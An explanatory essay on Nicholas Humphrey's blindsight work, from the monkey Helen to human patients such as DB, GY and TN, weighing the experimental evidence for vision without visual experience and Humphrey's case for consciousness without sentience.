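# Nicholas Humphrey's blindsight research and the case for consciousness without sentience

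## What the monkey Helen could see without her striate cortex

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, can respond correctly to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. This ability is called blindsight. The English psychologist Nicholas Humphrey found something like it in a rhesus monkey called Helen, whom he studied for seven or eight years from 1966. He has since argued that a brain can perceive, decide and even be conscious of its own information without feeling anything. He uses the word "sentience" for experience with a felt quality, such as the redness of red or the hurt of a sting. In his view, sentience is something extra that a capable animal or machine might do without.

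### Two routes from the eye to the brain

Most of the signal from a monkey's eye goes to a relay in the thalamus, the lateral geniculate nucleus, and from there to the striate cortex (also called V1, or primary visual cortex), which supplies the other visual areas of the cortex. A second route runs from the eye to the superior colliculus in the midbrain (called the optic tectum in frogs). Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, describes this midbrain route as descended from the visual system that fishes, frogs and reptiles use, and the cortical route as newer.

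The division into two routes is a simplification. Lawrence Weiskrantz, the neuropsychologist who supervised Humphrey's doctorate at Cambridge, counted ten separate targets of the retina in the primate brain. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) adds that the pathways that bypass V1 contain five times as many fibres as an intact auditory nerve. Some of them run to the colliculus and on through the thalamus to visual cortex outside V1. A few cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus also survive the loss of V1 and project to those same outer areas. A monkey without V1 therefore has more visual equipment than a frog, because it keeps most of its visual cortex even though that cortex has lost its main input.

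*Roots of blindsight* (2004), a historical chapter by Weiskrantz, describes late nineteenth-century evidence from the physiologist Hermann Munk and others suggesting that people without striate cortex have no vision left and that monkeys probably have none either. Heinrich Klüver at the University of Chicago later ran formal tests in which monkeys without striate cortex chose between two stimuli for a reward. He found that they could tell a lighter thing from a darker one but could not tell shapes or objects apart. In an MIT lecture on this history, the neuroscientist Gerald Schneider mentions that Karl Lashley got much the same result with rats. Weiskrantz found that monkeys without striate cortex could also tell a speckled pattern from a plain grey of equal average brightness, but he supposed that the speckles merely caused more activity in the retina.

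Part of the problem was the method, since an animal in a choice box has no chance to show that it can turn towards something. Schneider watched hamsters outside such boxes and found that those without visual cortex failed pattern tests but still turned towards objects, while those without a colliculus passed pattern tests but could not find anything by sight. He also found a study from the 1930s in which rabbits without visual cortex ran to the people who carried their food. Few people had noticed the study, and it was inconclusive because rabbits hear very well and may have been following sound.

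Humphrey's doubts grew out of his doctoral work, in which he recorded from single cells in the monkey colliculus and found that they responded to visual stimuli. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1968) had noted in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog on land hunts by vision and escapes its enemies mainly by seeing them. Humphrey wondered why a monkey couldn't see with its colliculus if a frog could see with its tectum. He acknowledged the debt in the title of a 1970 paper, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Monkey's Brain*.

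### Helen learns to use her eyes

Weiskrantz had operated on Helen about a year before Humphrey met her, and by then she appeared to be completely blind. While Weiskrantz was away at a conference, Humphrey sat and played with her, giving her a treat whenever she tried to engage with him by sight. Within a few hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. A sceptic could say that she smelled the apple or heard his hand move, but within a week she was also reaching out to touch a small flashing light. Humphrey and Weiskrantz published their first results in *Nature* as *Vision in Monkeys After Removal of Striate Cortex* (1967).

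Rhesus monkeys are hard to tame, and experimenters usually left them in their cages. Humphrey took Helen out for walks, and in open surroundings she did things she had no reason to do in a cage. Seven years after those first sessions, she could run around a complex arena, avoid the obstacles in it and pick peanuts off the floor. *New Scientist* put her on its cover in 1972 as "A blind monkey that sees everything".

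Helen seemed blind for a whole year. *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, Humphrey's full account of the case (1974), describes her remaining capacity as "initially unexpressed", which suggests that it was there from the start but unused. Work on cats offers a possible explanation. James Sprague, an anatomist at the University of Pennsylvania, removed a very large area of cortex from one side of a cat's brain, and the cat stopped turning towards things on the opposite side. The loss was lasting, but when he then removed the colliculus on the undamaged side, the cat at once began to turn towards them again. Schneider attributes the result to the wiring, in which the cortex excites the colliculus on its own side and each colliculus inhibits the other. A colliculus that has lost its cortical excitation can stop responding even though it still receives input from the eye, and it recovers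 when the other colliculus no longer inhibits it. Nobody demonstrated this mechanism in Helen. Her lesion was on both sides and much smaller than those of Sprague's cats, and her vision came back with practice, without further surgery.

There is better evidence that the colliculus helps monkeys see without V1. *Implicit Selective Attention*, a review of how the midbrain directs attention, cites experiments in which researchers destroyed the colliculus of monkeys without V1, or temporarily blocked its connection to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. It reports that both procedures impaired their remaining vision.

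### The kind of vision she had

Helen's running around an arena looked so much like ordinary sight that her failures were hard to notice. Humphrey found some of them with a simple apparatus, which Schneider describes in detail. It was a large, round white board with two small raised areas where Humphrey could place a stimulus. Helen could reach out and touch either one for a raisin or a peanut. Humphrey turned the board between trials to change their positions.

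When Humphrey paired a black disk 6 centimetres across with disks of other sizes, Helen reached for the larger one, and chose at random when the two were equal. Frogs also go for the larger of two objects, until it is big enough that they treat it as a predator. Humphrey took the preference as a measure of *salience*, meaning how strongly a stimulus attracts a reaching or turning movement. A red disk drew 65% of the reaches when paired with a horizontal black bar, which drew 35%. A plus sign drew 52% and a circle 48%.

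Then he changed the rule and rewarded only one member of each pair. The monkey could learn to pick either the red disk or the bar, even the one it had liked less, but it never learned to choose between the plus sign and the circle. Training also failed with other pairs whose members were equally or almost equally salient, including pairs that differed in colour, however different the two objects looked to a person. Schneider thinks the monkey was monitoring its own inclination to reach and using the strength of that inclination as the cue, so it could tell the objects apart without seeing their shapes, at least at that stage of its recovery.

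Outside the test apparatus, Helen could find her way around but could not recognise faces or food by sight, according to the summary of her case by Bridge et al. in *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage*. Humphrey concluded in 1974 that she had regained an "effective, though limited" use of vision, and that she had kept "ambient" vision but permanently lost "focal" vision. The terms come from a scheme that the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen proposed in 1968, one of several from those years that Goodale and Milner, in *One brain*, recall as revolutionary at the time. Ambient vision locates objects and gaps in the space around the body and guides movement among them, while focal vision examines a small region in detail and identifies what is there.

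Bridge and her co-workers came across a second monkey with a similar split between getting around and doing visual tasks. Monkey S, a seven-year-old rhesus female, leapt easily between the perches of her enclosure. A clinical neurologist and two neuroscientists watched her there and saw nothing unusual in how she moved or turned towards others. But she made almost no progress on visual tasks. In one, she only had to touch a single coloured character that appeared somewhere on a screen, and she managed about 40 rewarded trials in 33 minutes, where other monkeys do about 100 in 18 to 25. If someone held out a treat, she would run past it repeatedly and grab it sideways on the way. A brain scan then showed that she had almost no V1, probably from birth or before. The comparison with Helen is limited because monkey S had her whole life to adapt, and her trainers were preparing her for a study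 of decision-making, not measuring her sight. Still, nobody had to coax her into using her eyes.

Humphrey's abstract says that the surgery removed Helen's striate cortex "almost totally", so a surviving scrap of it may have helped her see. But that can't be the general explanation, since Weiskrantz points to monkeys that kept some vision after confirmed complete removal.

Humphrey also noticed that Helen seemed unsure of herself, though this is harder to measure. When she was upset or frightened, she lost confidence and stumbled about as if she were in the dark again. He suspected that she still doubted she could see, and he called his 1972 article in *New Scientist* "Seeing and nothingness". The observation is suggestive, but vision that was weak and newly learned might also break down under stress, whether or not it came with any experience.

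### Asking a monkey whether it sees

Helen's case could not settle the matter, because nobody could ask her what she saw. Unless a person with blindsight says "I see nothing there", the condition looks like poor but useful vision. Experimenters also could not have taught Helen one signal for "I see a light" and another for "I don't", because she had lost V1 on both sides and had no region of normal vision in which to learn them.

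Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig got around this in 1995 with three monkeys that lacked V1 on one side only. Such an animal has a blind field, the half of the visual field that the missing cortex used to serve, and sees normally in the other half. According to Weiskrantz's account, Cowey and Stoerig first confirmed that the monkeys were excellent at locating patches of light in the blind field when a light was always present. They then trained the animals in the intact field on a random mixture of trials with and without a light. When there was no light, the monkey had to press a separate "no light" panel. In the test, a light occasionally appeared in the blind field. The monkeys consistently pressed the "no light" panel, even though they could locate such lights very well when the task didn't give them that option.

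This is as close to "I see nothing" as a monkey had come, but there are other possible explanations. A cautious monkey with faint vision might do well when it has to choose a place, yet still answer "nothing" when in doubt. Or the light might have been visible but strange. The monkeys had learned to report lights that looked normal, so an odd glimmer may have seemed more like a blank.

In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) also list several weaknesses in the design. Months passed between the two tasks. The "no light" panel, a large outlined square, was visible only in the second task. It may have attracted the monkeys' gaze, because monkeys without V1 on one side tend to look first at whatever stands out in their good field. There was no comparison with faint lights in normal vision, where people can also locate things they fail to report.

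Masatoshi Yoshida and Tadashi Isa therefore ran a stricter version in Japan with two macaques, T and A. *Protocol for making an animal model of “blindsight” in macaque monkeys* (Takakuwa, Isa and colleagues, 2022) later described the general procedure used by Isa's group, in which monkeys learn a visual task before the operation and train on it again afterwards. In Yoshida and Isa's forced-choice task, a spot of light appeared in one of two places, and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, the spot appeared on only some trials, and the monkey earned juice by looking at it when it appeared and by holding its gaze still when it did not. The monkeys did both tasks in the same session.

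To compare the two scores, suppose a monkey sees the spot on a fraction *s* of trials and guesses between the two places on the rest. Its forced-choice score *F* will be *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, so *s* = 2*F* − 1, which is the fraction of spots it should detect in the yes-no task.

| Where the spot appeared | Monkey | Forced choice, correct | Yes-no, predicted | Yes-no, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind field, bright | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
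| Blind field, bright | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Normal field, faint | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Normal field, faint | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The prediction holds for faint spots in the normal field but fails badly in the blind field. There, the monkeys missed around half of the spots, though they could locate more than nine in ten when they had to.

The formula crudely treats every spot as either seen or missed outright, and it ignores caution. So Yoshida and Isa also varied how often a spot appeared, which made the monkeys more or less willing to answer "yes", and used the resulting hits and false alarms to separate sensitivity from willingness. Both animals' sensitivity in the blind field was still lower in the yes-no task than in forced choice, while faint spots in the normal field produced no such gap. Contrary to the objection about caution, the monkeys leaned towards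 "yes" in the blind field, clearly in monkey T and just short of statistical significance in monkey A. The objection about a strange-looking light is also weaker, because over thousands of trials the monkeys could earn juice by responding to any glimmer, strange or not.

The experiment leaves open whether the monkeys had some experience of the spots. They caught half of them in the yes-no task, whereas Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys had caught almost none. Yoshida and Isa suggest that either a guess about whether something is there may succeed without awareness, or the monkeys had a vague sense that something was happening, which some human patients report. They lean towards the first explanation because the patient G.Y. showed a gap between the two tasks only with stationary stimuli, and theirs were stationary. But this extrapolates from one man to two monkeys, and they say they cannot decide.

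Isa's group has also tested whether a monkey can learn from something in its blind field. Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues (2021), in *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, had two monkeys search a blank screen with their eyes for an invisible target area. Once a monkey's gaze had rested in the area for 30 milliseconds, a visual cue appeared at the edge of the screen, in either the intact or the blind field, and juice followed two seconds later. Search times fell significantly in 12 of the 15 analysed sessions with the cue in the blind field, and in all 20 with the cue in the intact field. The two conditions were not equally difficult, so the difference is a poor measure of how well the monkeys learned in each. The monkeys did not learn when they got juice without the cue, which shows that their learning in the blind-field sessions depended on the cue.

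The monkeys' behavior after the cue is more telling. They stopped searching and looked elsewhere when it appeared in the intact field, but kept searching in and around the right place when it appeared in the blind field, even though they were learning the location from that same cue. Kato and colleagues conclude that the monkeys were either unaware of the cue or unsure that it had appeared, and their data do not distinguish between these possibilities.

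## Blindsight in people and whether it is vision without experience

Helen's case could not settle whether someone can use vision without experiencing anything. The human cases that followed seemed likely to, because people can say what they see.

Doctors noticed remnants of sight in soldiers with brain injuries as early as 1917, according to Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*. In 1973 Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost at MIT measured a patient's eye movements and found that he had a slight tendency to look towards things he did not report seeing. Weiskrantz and his colleagues published their study of the patient known as DB a year later.

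### Patients DB and GY

Surgeons had removed a growth affecting DB's right visual cortex, and he said he saw nothing in the left half of his visual field. Humphrey's 2025 article reverses the sides. Weiskrantz asked DB to guess despite his protests. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the tasks. When DB moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, they matched its position only weakly. When he reached for the place with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance, and he did better with larger figures. Humphrey recalls that DB was more surprised than anyone and did not feel that the successful guesses came from him.

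DB did sometimes report feelings about what he was shown, though. He had a "feeling" that the O was "smooth" and the X "jagged". When he had to choose between red and green, he said "green" if he had a stronger feeling of something being there and "red" if he felt there was nothing. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips collects these remarks and several reasons to be careful with the case. Metal clips in DB's brain have prevented anyone from mapping the damage properly. Weiskrantz later found that DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he had probably been relying on the orientation of lines rather than on shape. DB also seems to have recovered some genuine sight over the years. Alan Cowey thought it would be ironic if the discovery of blindsight turned out to rest on a patient who didn't have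 it.

Researchers have studied GY far more. He lost nearly all of the striate cortex on the left side in a road accident at age eight, and with it most of his vision to the right. In 1997 Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a small black disk three times during one of two short intervals, and GY had to say which one. In one condition they told him beforehand where the disk would appear. At two places in his blind field, he was right on 98 and 97 of 100 trials and reported awareness on 65 and 62.

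GY reported awareness on 65 of the 100 trials and said afterwards that he had been "seeing a lot", which is some evidence that he sees something on his blind side. He reported no awareness on the other 35, but he made only two mistakes in all, so he was right on at least 33 of them. Weiskrantz and most of the field have taken correct answers without reported awareness as vision without awareness.

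### The response-criterion argument

Phillips thinks people with blindsight see consciously, but that their vision is very poor and different in quality from ordinary sight, and that they are reluctant to report it. John Campion, Richard Latto and Y. M. Smith made a similar argument in 1983, attributing blindsight to degraded vision and a change in how patients decide what to report.

The argument uses signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people can tell a signal from noise and how willing they are to report one. The theory assumes that the visual system produces some activity on every trial, even when nothing is there, and that the amount follows a bell curve. A stimulus shifts the curve upwards. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is the person's sensitivity, *d'*. The person reports a stimulus only when the activity exceeds a threshold called the response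 criterion.

Take a subject with *d'* = 1.5 and a criterion 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of the noise. When there is a stimulus, the average activity is 1.5, so the criterion is one standard deviation above that average, and activity stays below it 84% of the time. The subject therefore says "nothing there" on about 84% of trials with a stimulus. (He wrongly reports one on only about 0.6% of trials without.)

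Now give the same subject two intervals, only one of which contains a stimulus, and ask him which it was. He no longer needs a criterion, because he can pick whichever interval produced more activity. The difference between the two has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, he will be right with probability

Φ(1.5/√2) = Φ(1.06) ≈ 0.86.

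He is right about 83% of the time even on those trials where he would have said "nothing there" to both intervals.

The example shows how someone with a single weak signal can often deny seeing a stimulus and still guess well about it. It does not show that patients are like this or that the signal is conscious. Phillips argues that the signal is conscious on grounds of simplicity. He says that ordinary vision already gives us a conscious signal and a criterion, so we should not add an unconscious signal unless we need one to explain the data.

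There is good evidence that GY, at least, is reluctant to say he sees a stimulus. In 1998, Paul Azzopardi and Cowey measured his criterion from the neutral point halfway between the two curves and got 1.867 when he had to answer yes or no. (The invented subject above scores 1.75 on this scale.) In forced choice, GY had almost no bias. Phillips points out that people with normal sight also become cautious when they can barely see a stimulus, and that GY is extreme compared with them but not wholly exceptional.

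People with blindsight may be reluctant to report an experience partly because it is hardly recognisable as sight. Iona Alexander and Cowey found in 2010 that GY could tell red from blue 92% of the time, but only 48% of the time, which is chance, if he closed his eyes and opened them after the colour had appeared. He seemed to be using the sudden change, and they concluded that blindsight detects "events" that stand out more or less strongly. The idea goes back to Humphrey's work on salience with Helen. GY has compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background and to "a mouse under a blanket", and someone with vision like that could honestly deny seeing anything.

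GY's responses also depended on how the question was worded. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth told him to press a button when he saw something, and he responded to almost nothing in his blind field. When they told him to press it when he was *aware* of something, he responded to the same lights across substantial parts of that field. Weiskrantz used the term type 2 blindsight for such cases, in which the patient has a feeling that something happened but no visual experience of it. In type 1, the patient has no awareness at all. Phillips objects that GY sometimes talks about seeing, as he did in 1997, and not just about feelings.

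Phillips also suspects that GY has reasons to avoid that word. Laboratories around the world have flown GY in, he reads the papers about himself, and his fame depends on his performing without awareness. This is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence for Phillips's own view, because a man sensitive to what experimenters expect may report more awareness when they seem to be looking for it.

### Where GY's results resist the argument

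Reluctance alone should not produce the gap in sensitivity that Yoshida and Isa found in their monkeys. Azzopardi and Cowey had already found such a gap in GY for stationary stimuli. He was more sensitive in forced choice than in the yes-no test, even after the standard correction for the advantage of having two intervals to compare, while people with normal sight showed no difference. For moving stimuli, GY's two sensitivities agreed, and Azzopardi and Cowey accepted that his blindsight for these stimuli might be only a difference in criterion.

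They also suggested, in 2001, how a single signal could produce the gap. The usual calculation of sensitivity assumes that the criterion stays fixed. If the criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of σ, the sensitivity measured in a yes-no test falls from *d'* to *d'*/√(1 + σ²). With σ = 1, a true sensitivity of 1.5 would be measured as 1.06. Forced choice avoids this problem because it needs no criterion. GY's answers to some stimuli depended on his previous answers, as this explanation predicts.

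To explain why GY's criterion shifts only for stationary things, Phillips suggests that people keep a criterion steady by drawing on past experience. GY has very little to draw on for his blind side, because he relies on his good side in daily life, and movement may be the one thing he does notice there. Phillips admits that this is speculative. It also fits the monkeys less well than GY, because they had practised for thousands of trials and leaned towards "yes" in the blind field. Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, add that a shifting criterion is also compatible with unconscious vision. If a patient's reports don't reliably match his experience, a correct "yes" need not mean that he consciously saw anything.

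In another experiment, Navindra Persaud and Cowey showed GY a grating in the upper or lower part of his blind field and told him to choose the part where it was *not*. At high contrast he chose the grating's actual position 62% of the time, nearly as often as when they told him to find it (64%). On his sighted side he followed both instructions better as the contrast rose. Persaud and Cowey reasoned that he would have avoided the grating if he had been conscious of it. Phillips replies that GY may have kept choosing the part with the stronger signal unless he was sure he saw the grating. With a very high criterion for being sure, he would hardly ever have switched to the other part. That accounts for the scores, but they don't show whether GY followed such a rule.

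All of these replies assume that the criterion governs what patients *say*. The brain might instead apply a threshold earlier, to determine whether visual activity becomes an experience, and a patient whose threshold was too high would have nothing to report. In a 2021 comment on Phillips, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau argued that criterion effects can be perceptual, and that even where some awareness survives, it is clearly worse than the patient's sensitivity would suggest. Phillips had already answered a version of this in his article. He wrote that a perceptual criterion adds a second process, and that changes in instructions or in the available answers are more likely to affect what people say than what they see. The point about instructions and answers has some force when GY gives different answers to the same lights, but less when patients keep reporting nothing, because the two kinds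 of criterion can then produce identical scores.

### Asking patients for more than yes or no

If patients have faint experiences that they don't call seeing, a finer scale of answers should reveal them. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) tried this in *Seeing without Seeing* with GR, a 31-year-old woman who had lost the upper right quarter of her vision after a haemorrhage. They flashed a triangle, a circle or a square, and she had to name the shape and say whether she had seen it. In the blind quarter, she correctly named 6 of the 7 shapes she said she had seen and 12 of the 26 she said she had not. Guessing would give about 9 correct answers out of 26.

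Overgaard and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four steps: not seen, weak glimpse, almost clear image and clear image. GR's accuracy in the blind quarter rose with the clarity she reported, just as it did where her vision was good. When they counted only "clear image" as seen, they got almost the same pattern as in the first experiment, so GR had apparently been reporting anything less than clear as "not seen".

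Getting 12 right out of 26 could easily be luck, so it is doubtful whether GR had shown any blindsight for the scale to explain away. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) also point out in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* that those 33 trials were spread over 11 places and three durations. GR may simply have done better, and seen more, when a shape stayed longer in a less damaged part of her field.

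Their own patient, SL, had lost her entire left striate cortex. They showed her every stimulus in the same place for 72 milliseconds, with 320 trials for each feature. When she had to say whether she had seen the feature or guessed it, she answered "guessed" on about 99% of the colour trials and was right on 60% of those. Her "guessed" answers were also above chance for orientation (57%), contrast (61%) and the direction of a moving bar (55%), but not for the direction of a grating. When she rated her experience on the four-step scale instead, she did better than chance only when she reported at least some experience.

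This is much better evidence for Phillips than GR's results are. But the question changed as well as the number of possible answers. SL first had to say whether she had perceived the *feature*, such as the stripes being vertical, and later how clear her experience was. A person can glimpse something and still be guessing which way its stripes run. The glimpse also may not have caused the better guesses, since a stronger signal in the brain might produce both by separate routes.

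Derrien and colleagues describe patients with the opposite combination, which they call *blindsense*. When allowed to say "I felt something", these patients correctly sense that a stimulus is present in the blind field, but in forced-choice tests they can neither detect nor identify it. Half of the patients in one group showed this pattern. Derrien and colleagues say the idea remains disputed, but if it holds up, it would be hard to explain with one conscious signal that serves both report and choice.

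Other researchers have looked for signs of awareness that do not depend on what a patient is willing to call seeing. For *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (2025), Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues recorded pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements in eight people with blindness from brain damage. All eight reported some experience or non-visual sensation in the blind field. Four did so on more than 10% of trials, and their descriptions varied widely. One said the images were "a little more washed out" than on his good side. Another felt something "like a vibration" and insisted that he had no vision there. The other four reported only about 6 to 12 instances each, some after moving their eyes towards the stimulus.

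The eye measures showed a response to blind-field stimuli in all four of the frequent reporters, but in only one of the four who rarely reported anything, a woman known as P5. Phillips can take this as support, since even people who mostly report nothing sometimes report something, and the eye responses largely match the reports. But Kronemer and colleagues did not select these patients for blindsight, and the four who rarely reported anything also failed to respond to the targets in the task, so they were not performing well while denying experience. P5 comes closest to that, because her eyes reacted to stimuli that she mostly did not report. Her eye responses could reflect awareness she did not mention or visual processing without awareness.

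### Patient TN

Most people with blindsight still see well in half of their visual field, and the contrast may make a faint experience in the blind half seem like nothing. TN can't make this comparison, because two strokes, 36 days apart, destroyed his visual cortex on both sides when he was 52. He called his condition "total darkness". *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction* reports that he uses a stick and needs a guide when he walks around, and that extensive tests had found no sign of visual awareness or of a working striate cortex.

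Even so, while TN was recovering from the second stroke, Alan Pegna discovered that he could guess the emotions on people's faces. National Geographic's *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly with no visual awareness* reports that TN's right amygdala, which helps process emotion, became active when he guessed. Three years after researchers first noticed him return a smile, they saw him move as if to avoid a collision in a corridor. Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues then had him walk down a corridor strewn with obstacles, without his stick or a guide, and he got past them all. In a later experiment in Geneva, de Gelder asked a reporter to stand silently in his path in a darkened room. TN stopped about a metre away and asked, "Is somebody there?", according to The Independent's *Out of mind, out of sight*. This single encounter doesn't rule out hearing, since even a person standing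 still may make some sound or alter the echoes in a room.

Humphrey later helped to examine TN, and he, de Gelder and Pegna published their observations online in 2024 as *On the bright side of blindsight*. *Blindsight colour perception opens up new questions about vision* (Young, 2025) describes their tests with coloured objects. An experimenter put a red and a green Lego block on a table and asked TN to reach for the red one. TN said this was impossible because he couldn't see any blocks. Asked to try again, he looked down, said "it's here" and grasped the red block in a single movement. With other objects he sometimes took up to a minute, turning them and holding them at different distances, before he said that the colour suddenly "pierced" his eye.

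TN repeatedly identified red things, but he had difficulty with blue and could not pick out green. Humphrey left this out in 2025 when he wrote that TN could "correctly identify the colours of objects". The failures matter because someone who notices only that red things stand out could find the red block without seeing colours in general, much as GY seems to have told colours apart by how strongly they struck him. The three investigators firmly believe that TN was responding to colour as people ordinarily understand it, because he succeeded with objects of different sizes and textures. But these were informal observations, not controlled trials. A guesser picks the right block out of two half the time, and without matched brightness, a fixed number of attempts and an experimenter who doesn't know the answer, it is hard to say what TN was relying on.

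To Phillips's side, TN seems to have poor conscious vision that he at first denies. He said he could see no blocks and then went straight to the right one, and when he took his time he reported being aware of the colour. Those who believe in unconscious vision can cite the earlier tests, which found no awareness in him, and the fact that he avoided obstacles while saying he saw nothing. They could add that a flash of colour after a minute's effort is weak evidence about how he walks down a corridor. Humphrey takes a third position, that TN is aware of what he perceives but has no visual sensations. But TN described a colour that pierces the eye, which sounds very much like a sensation and is therefore awkward for Humphrey's view.

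## How Humphrey separates perceiving, being conscious and feeling

Humphrey's view that TN is aware of what he perceives but has no visual sensations depends on separating perceiving, being conscious and feeling, which normally go together. Decades ago, blindsight led him to distinguish sensation from perception. In 2025 he went further and argued that blindsight may be a kind of consciousness.

### Sensation and perception

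In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 311*, a 2025 podcast interview, Humphrey explains the older distinction between perception and sensation with a red tomato. He perceives that the tomato is red, the same colour as a pillar box, and this perception represents something in the world. He also has a sensation of redness, which represents what the tomato's light is doing to him at his eyes. For Humphrey, a sensation also includes an evaluation. People perceive that a rock is hard, but they feel a pain as being in the toe and horrible.

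In his 2006 book *Seeing Red*, Humphrey argued that the brain produces sensation and perception in parallel from the same stimulus, and that perception is never conscious, according to the philosopher John Searle's review in The New York Review of Books. Humphrey thus denied that the brain works out what is there from a sensation that comes first. Besides blindsight, he cited people on LSD, who may have the sensation that a chair has become gigantic while still perceiving that it is a chair. This example is weaker because the size of a chair is a fact about the world, so by Humphrey's own definition the person seems to be misperceiving it.

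### From blindsight to a self

Humphrey's argument about what sensation is for has four steps:

1. People with blindsight perceive things without having visual sensations.
2. So perception does not need sensation.
3. So sensation must have evolved for something else.
4. People with blindsight disown their sight, so what sensation supplies is a self.

The evidence that people with blindsight have no visual sensations is disputed. If Phillips is right that they have poor conscious vision, Humphrey's argument lacks its starting premise.

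Even if some perception happens without sensation, ordinary perception might still rely on sensation. Searle points out that nobody expects a patient who has lost all of V1 to drive across the country or read a book. Humphrey said on The Jim Rutt Show that a blindsight patient can read, but he named no case, and DB failed even with some simple shapes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a friend and collaborator of Humphrey's, thought these limits were the essence of blindsight. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argued that a patient who learned to prompt himself would become conscious of his blind field again, but in much less detail.

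Brain damage is a poor way to settle whether sensation helps people see, because losing V1 also deprives the rest of the visual cortex of input, which would impair vision either way. According to Searle, Humphrey conceded in 2000 that at least some perceptions might have a "slight" conscious sensory component.

The claim that sensation must be for something rests more on evolutionary theory than on blindsight. In *Sentience*, Humphrey assumes that sensation arose by natural selection, which favours a trait only if it helps the animal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed and joked that consciousness seems to be "among the chronically unemployed". Humphrey answers that such a surprising faculty can hardly be a by-product of a complex brain. But useful traits have useless side effects. Blood is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen, and its colour usually does nothing for the animal.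 Humphrey's assumption is a sensible starting point, but he hasn't shown that it is true.

Humphrey's case for the self starts from DB, who did not feel that his correct guesses came from him. Humphrey asks us to imagine the same thing happening in every sense at once, with blind-touch and blind-hearing as well as blindsight, which would leave nobody to own the perceptions. He quotes David Hume, who could never catch himself without some perception and wrote that in sound sleep he "may truly be said not to exist".

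This is very different from what happened to DB, who disowned some guesses but kept his sense of who he was. Hume's sleeper doesn't help much either, because he has lost both thought and sensation, and the self might depend on either one. Searle describes being fully conscious while lying awake in a dark room, thinking about a philosophical problem and feeling little except the bedclothes. He still has some sensation, but his consciousness doesn't seem to depend much on it.

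Another, simpler explanation of why DB disowned his guesses is that he could not use what his blind side registered until someone asked him to guess. That alone could make a correct answer seem to come from nowhere. Block (1996), in *On A Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, describes a mistake people make when they use blindsight to work out what consciousness is for. They conclude that we need experience in order to act on what we see, because a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. Block argues that the patient lacks both the experience and the free use of the information, and that the second lack could explain his behaviour by itself.

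Humphrey has a theory of why a self would be useful. In the early 1970s he visited Dian Fossey's camp in Rwanda and saw that mountain gorillas had large brains but plenty of food and few predators. Their difficulties came from their quarrels, friendships and rivalries with one another. He concluded that gorillas have to be psychologists, and that an animal that knows what it is like to be itself can imagine being someone else. This is a plausible use for a self, but it leaves open whether a self has to be built from felt sensations.

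### Humphrey's 2025 revision

In *Sentience*, Humphrey still described the first human patient as seeming to have "unconscious vision". In his November 2025 paper, he suggests that Helen may have been *cognitively conscious* of what she saw, meaning that she had access to her own visual representations and could use them to judge and choose, even though seeing felt like nothing. He relies on global workspace theory, a model that doesn't include felt quality. In this model, the brain puts a selected set of representations on display, and a central processor with an overview of the display combines them and makes decisions for the whole animal.

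His evidence comes partly from his old films of Helen. In one, she walks up to an obstacle, pauses, leans left, leans right and then goes left. In another, she stares at a peanut just out of reach, gets ready to stretch out her arm but holds back. Humphrey calls this dithering, and he thinks she could only have chosen between alternatives if she was conscious of them.

That conclusion seems premature, because an animal can look undecided while two reaching or turning movements compete, before one is carried out. Helen's choices between disks had already suggested that stimuli competed to attract her movements. Humphrey also went back to the films after he had the idea, when he knew what he hoped to find.

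He also cites a conclusion from Isa's group that working memory and associative learning are possible in blindsight. But the monkeys that Kato and colleagues trained learned from a cue in the blind field while they kept searching as if it had never appeared, so this kind of learning is poor evidence of conscious access.

TN is a better case. Humphrey reports that TN was clearly aware of what he perceived and commented on it without prompting, including colours and the movements of living things. Most patients with blindsight deny any such awareness. Humphrey thinks this is because their brains are damaged on only one side, so normal vision in the good half of the field dominates and keeps them from recognising what they know about the other half. TN and Helen had no normal vision in either half, so they did not have this interference.

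This fits Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys, which also had damage on one side only. But several other explanations fit them too, and TN is one man, who himself sometimes denied seeing things.

Humphrey now sorts animals into three classes:

| Class | Humphrey's examples |
|---|---|
| Unconscious | Worms, jellyfish |
| Cognitively conscious but not sentient | Bees, octopuses, frogs |
| Cognitively conscious and sentient | Parrots, dogs, humans |

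He puts blindsight with the frogs, as vision that an animal can use knowingly but does not feel.

TN's remark that a colour "pierced" his eye is hard to fit into that class. He was describing an event at a sense organ by how it struck him, which is almost exactly how Humphrey defines a sensation. *On the bright side of blindsight*, which Humphrey co-wrote, states that TN "reported full awareness" of colour and that neither type 1 nor type 2 blindsight can explain this. The article also describes TN as responding to colour as he had before he went blind, according to Young.

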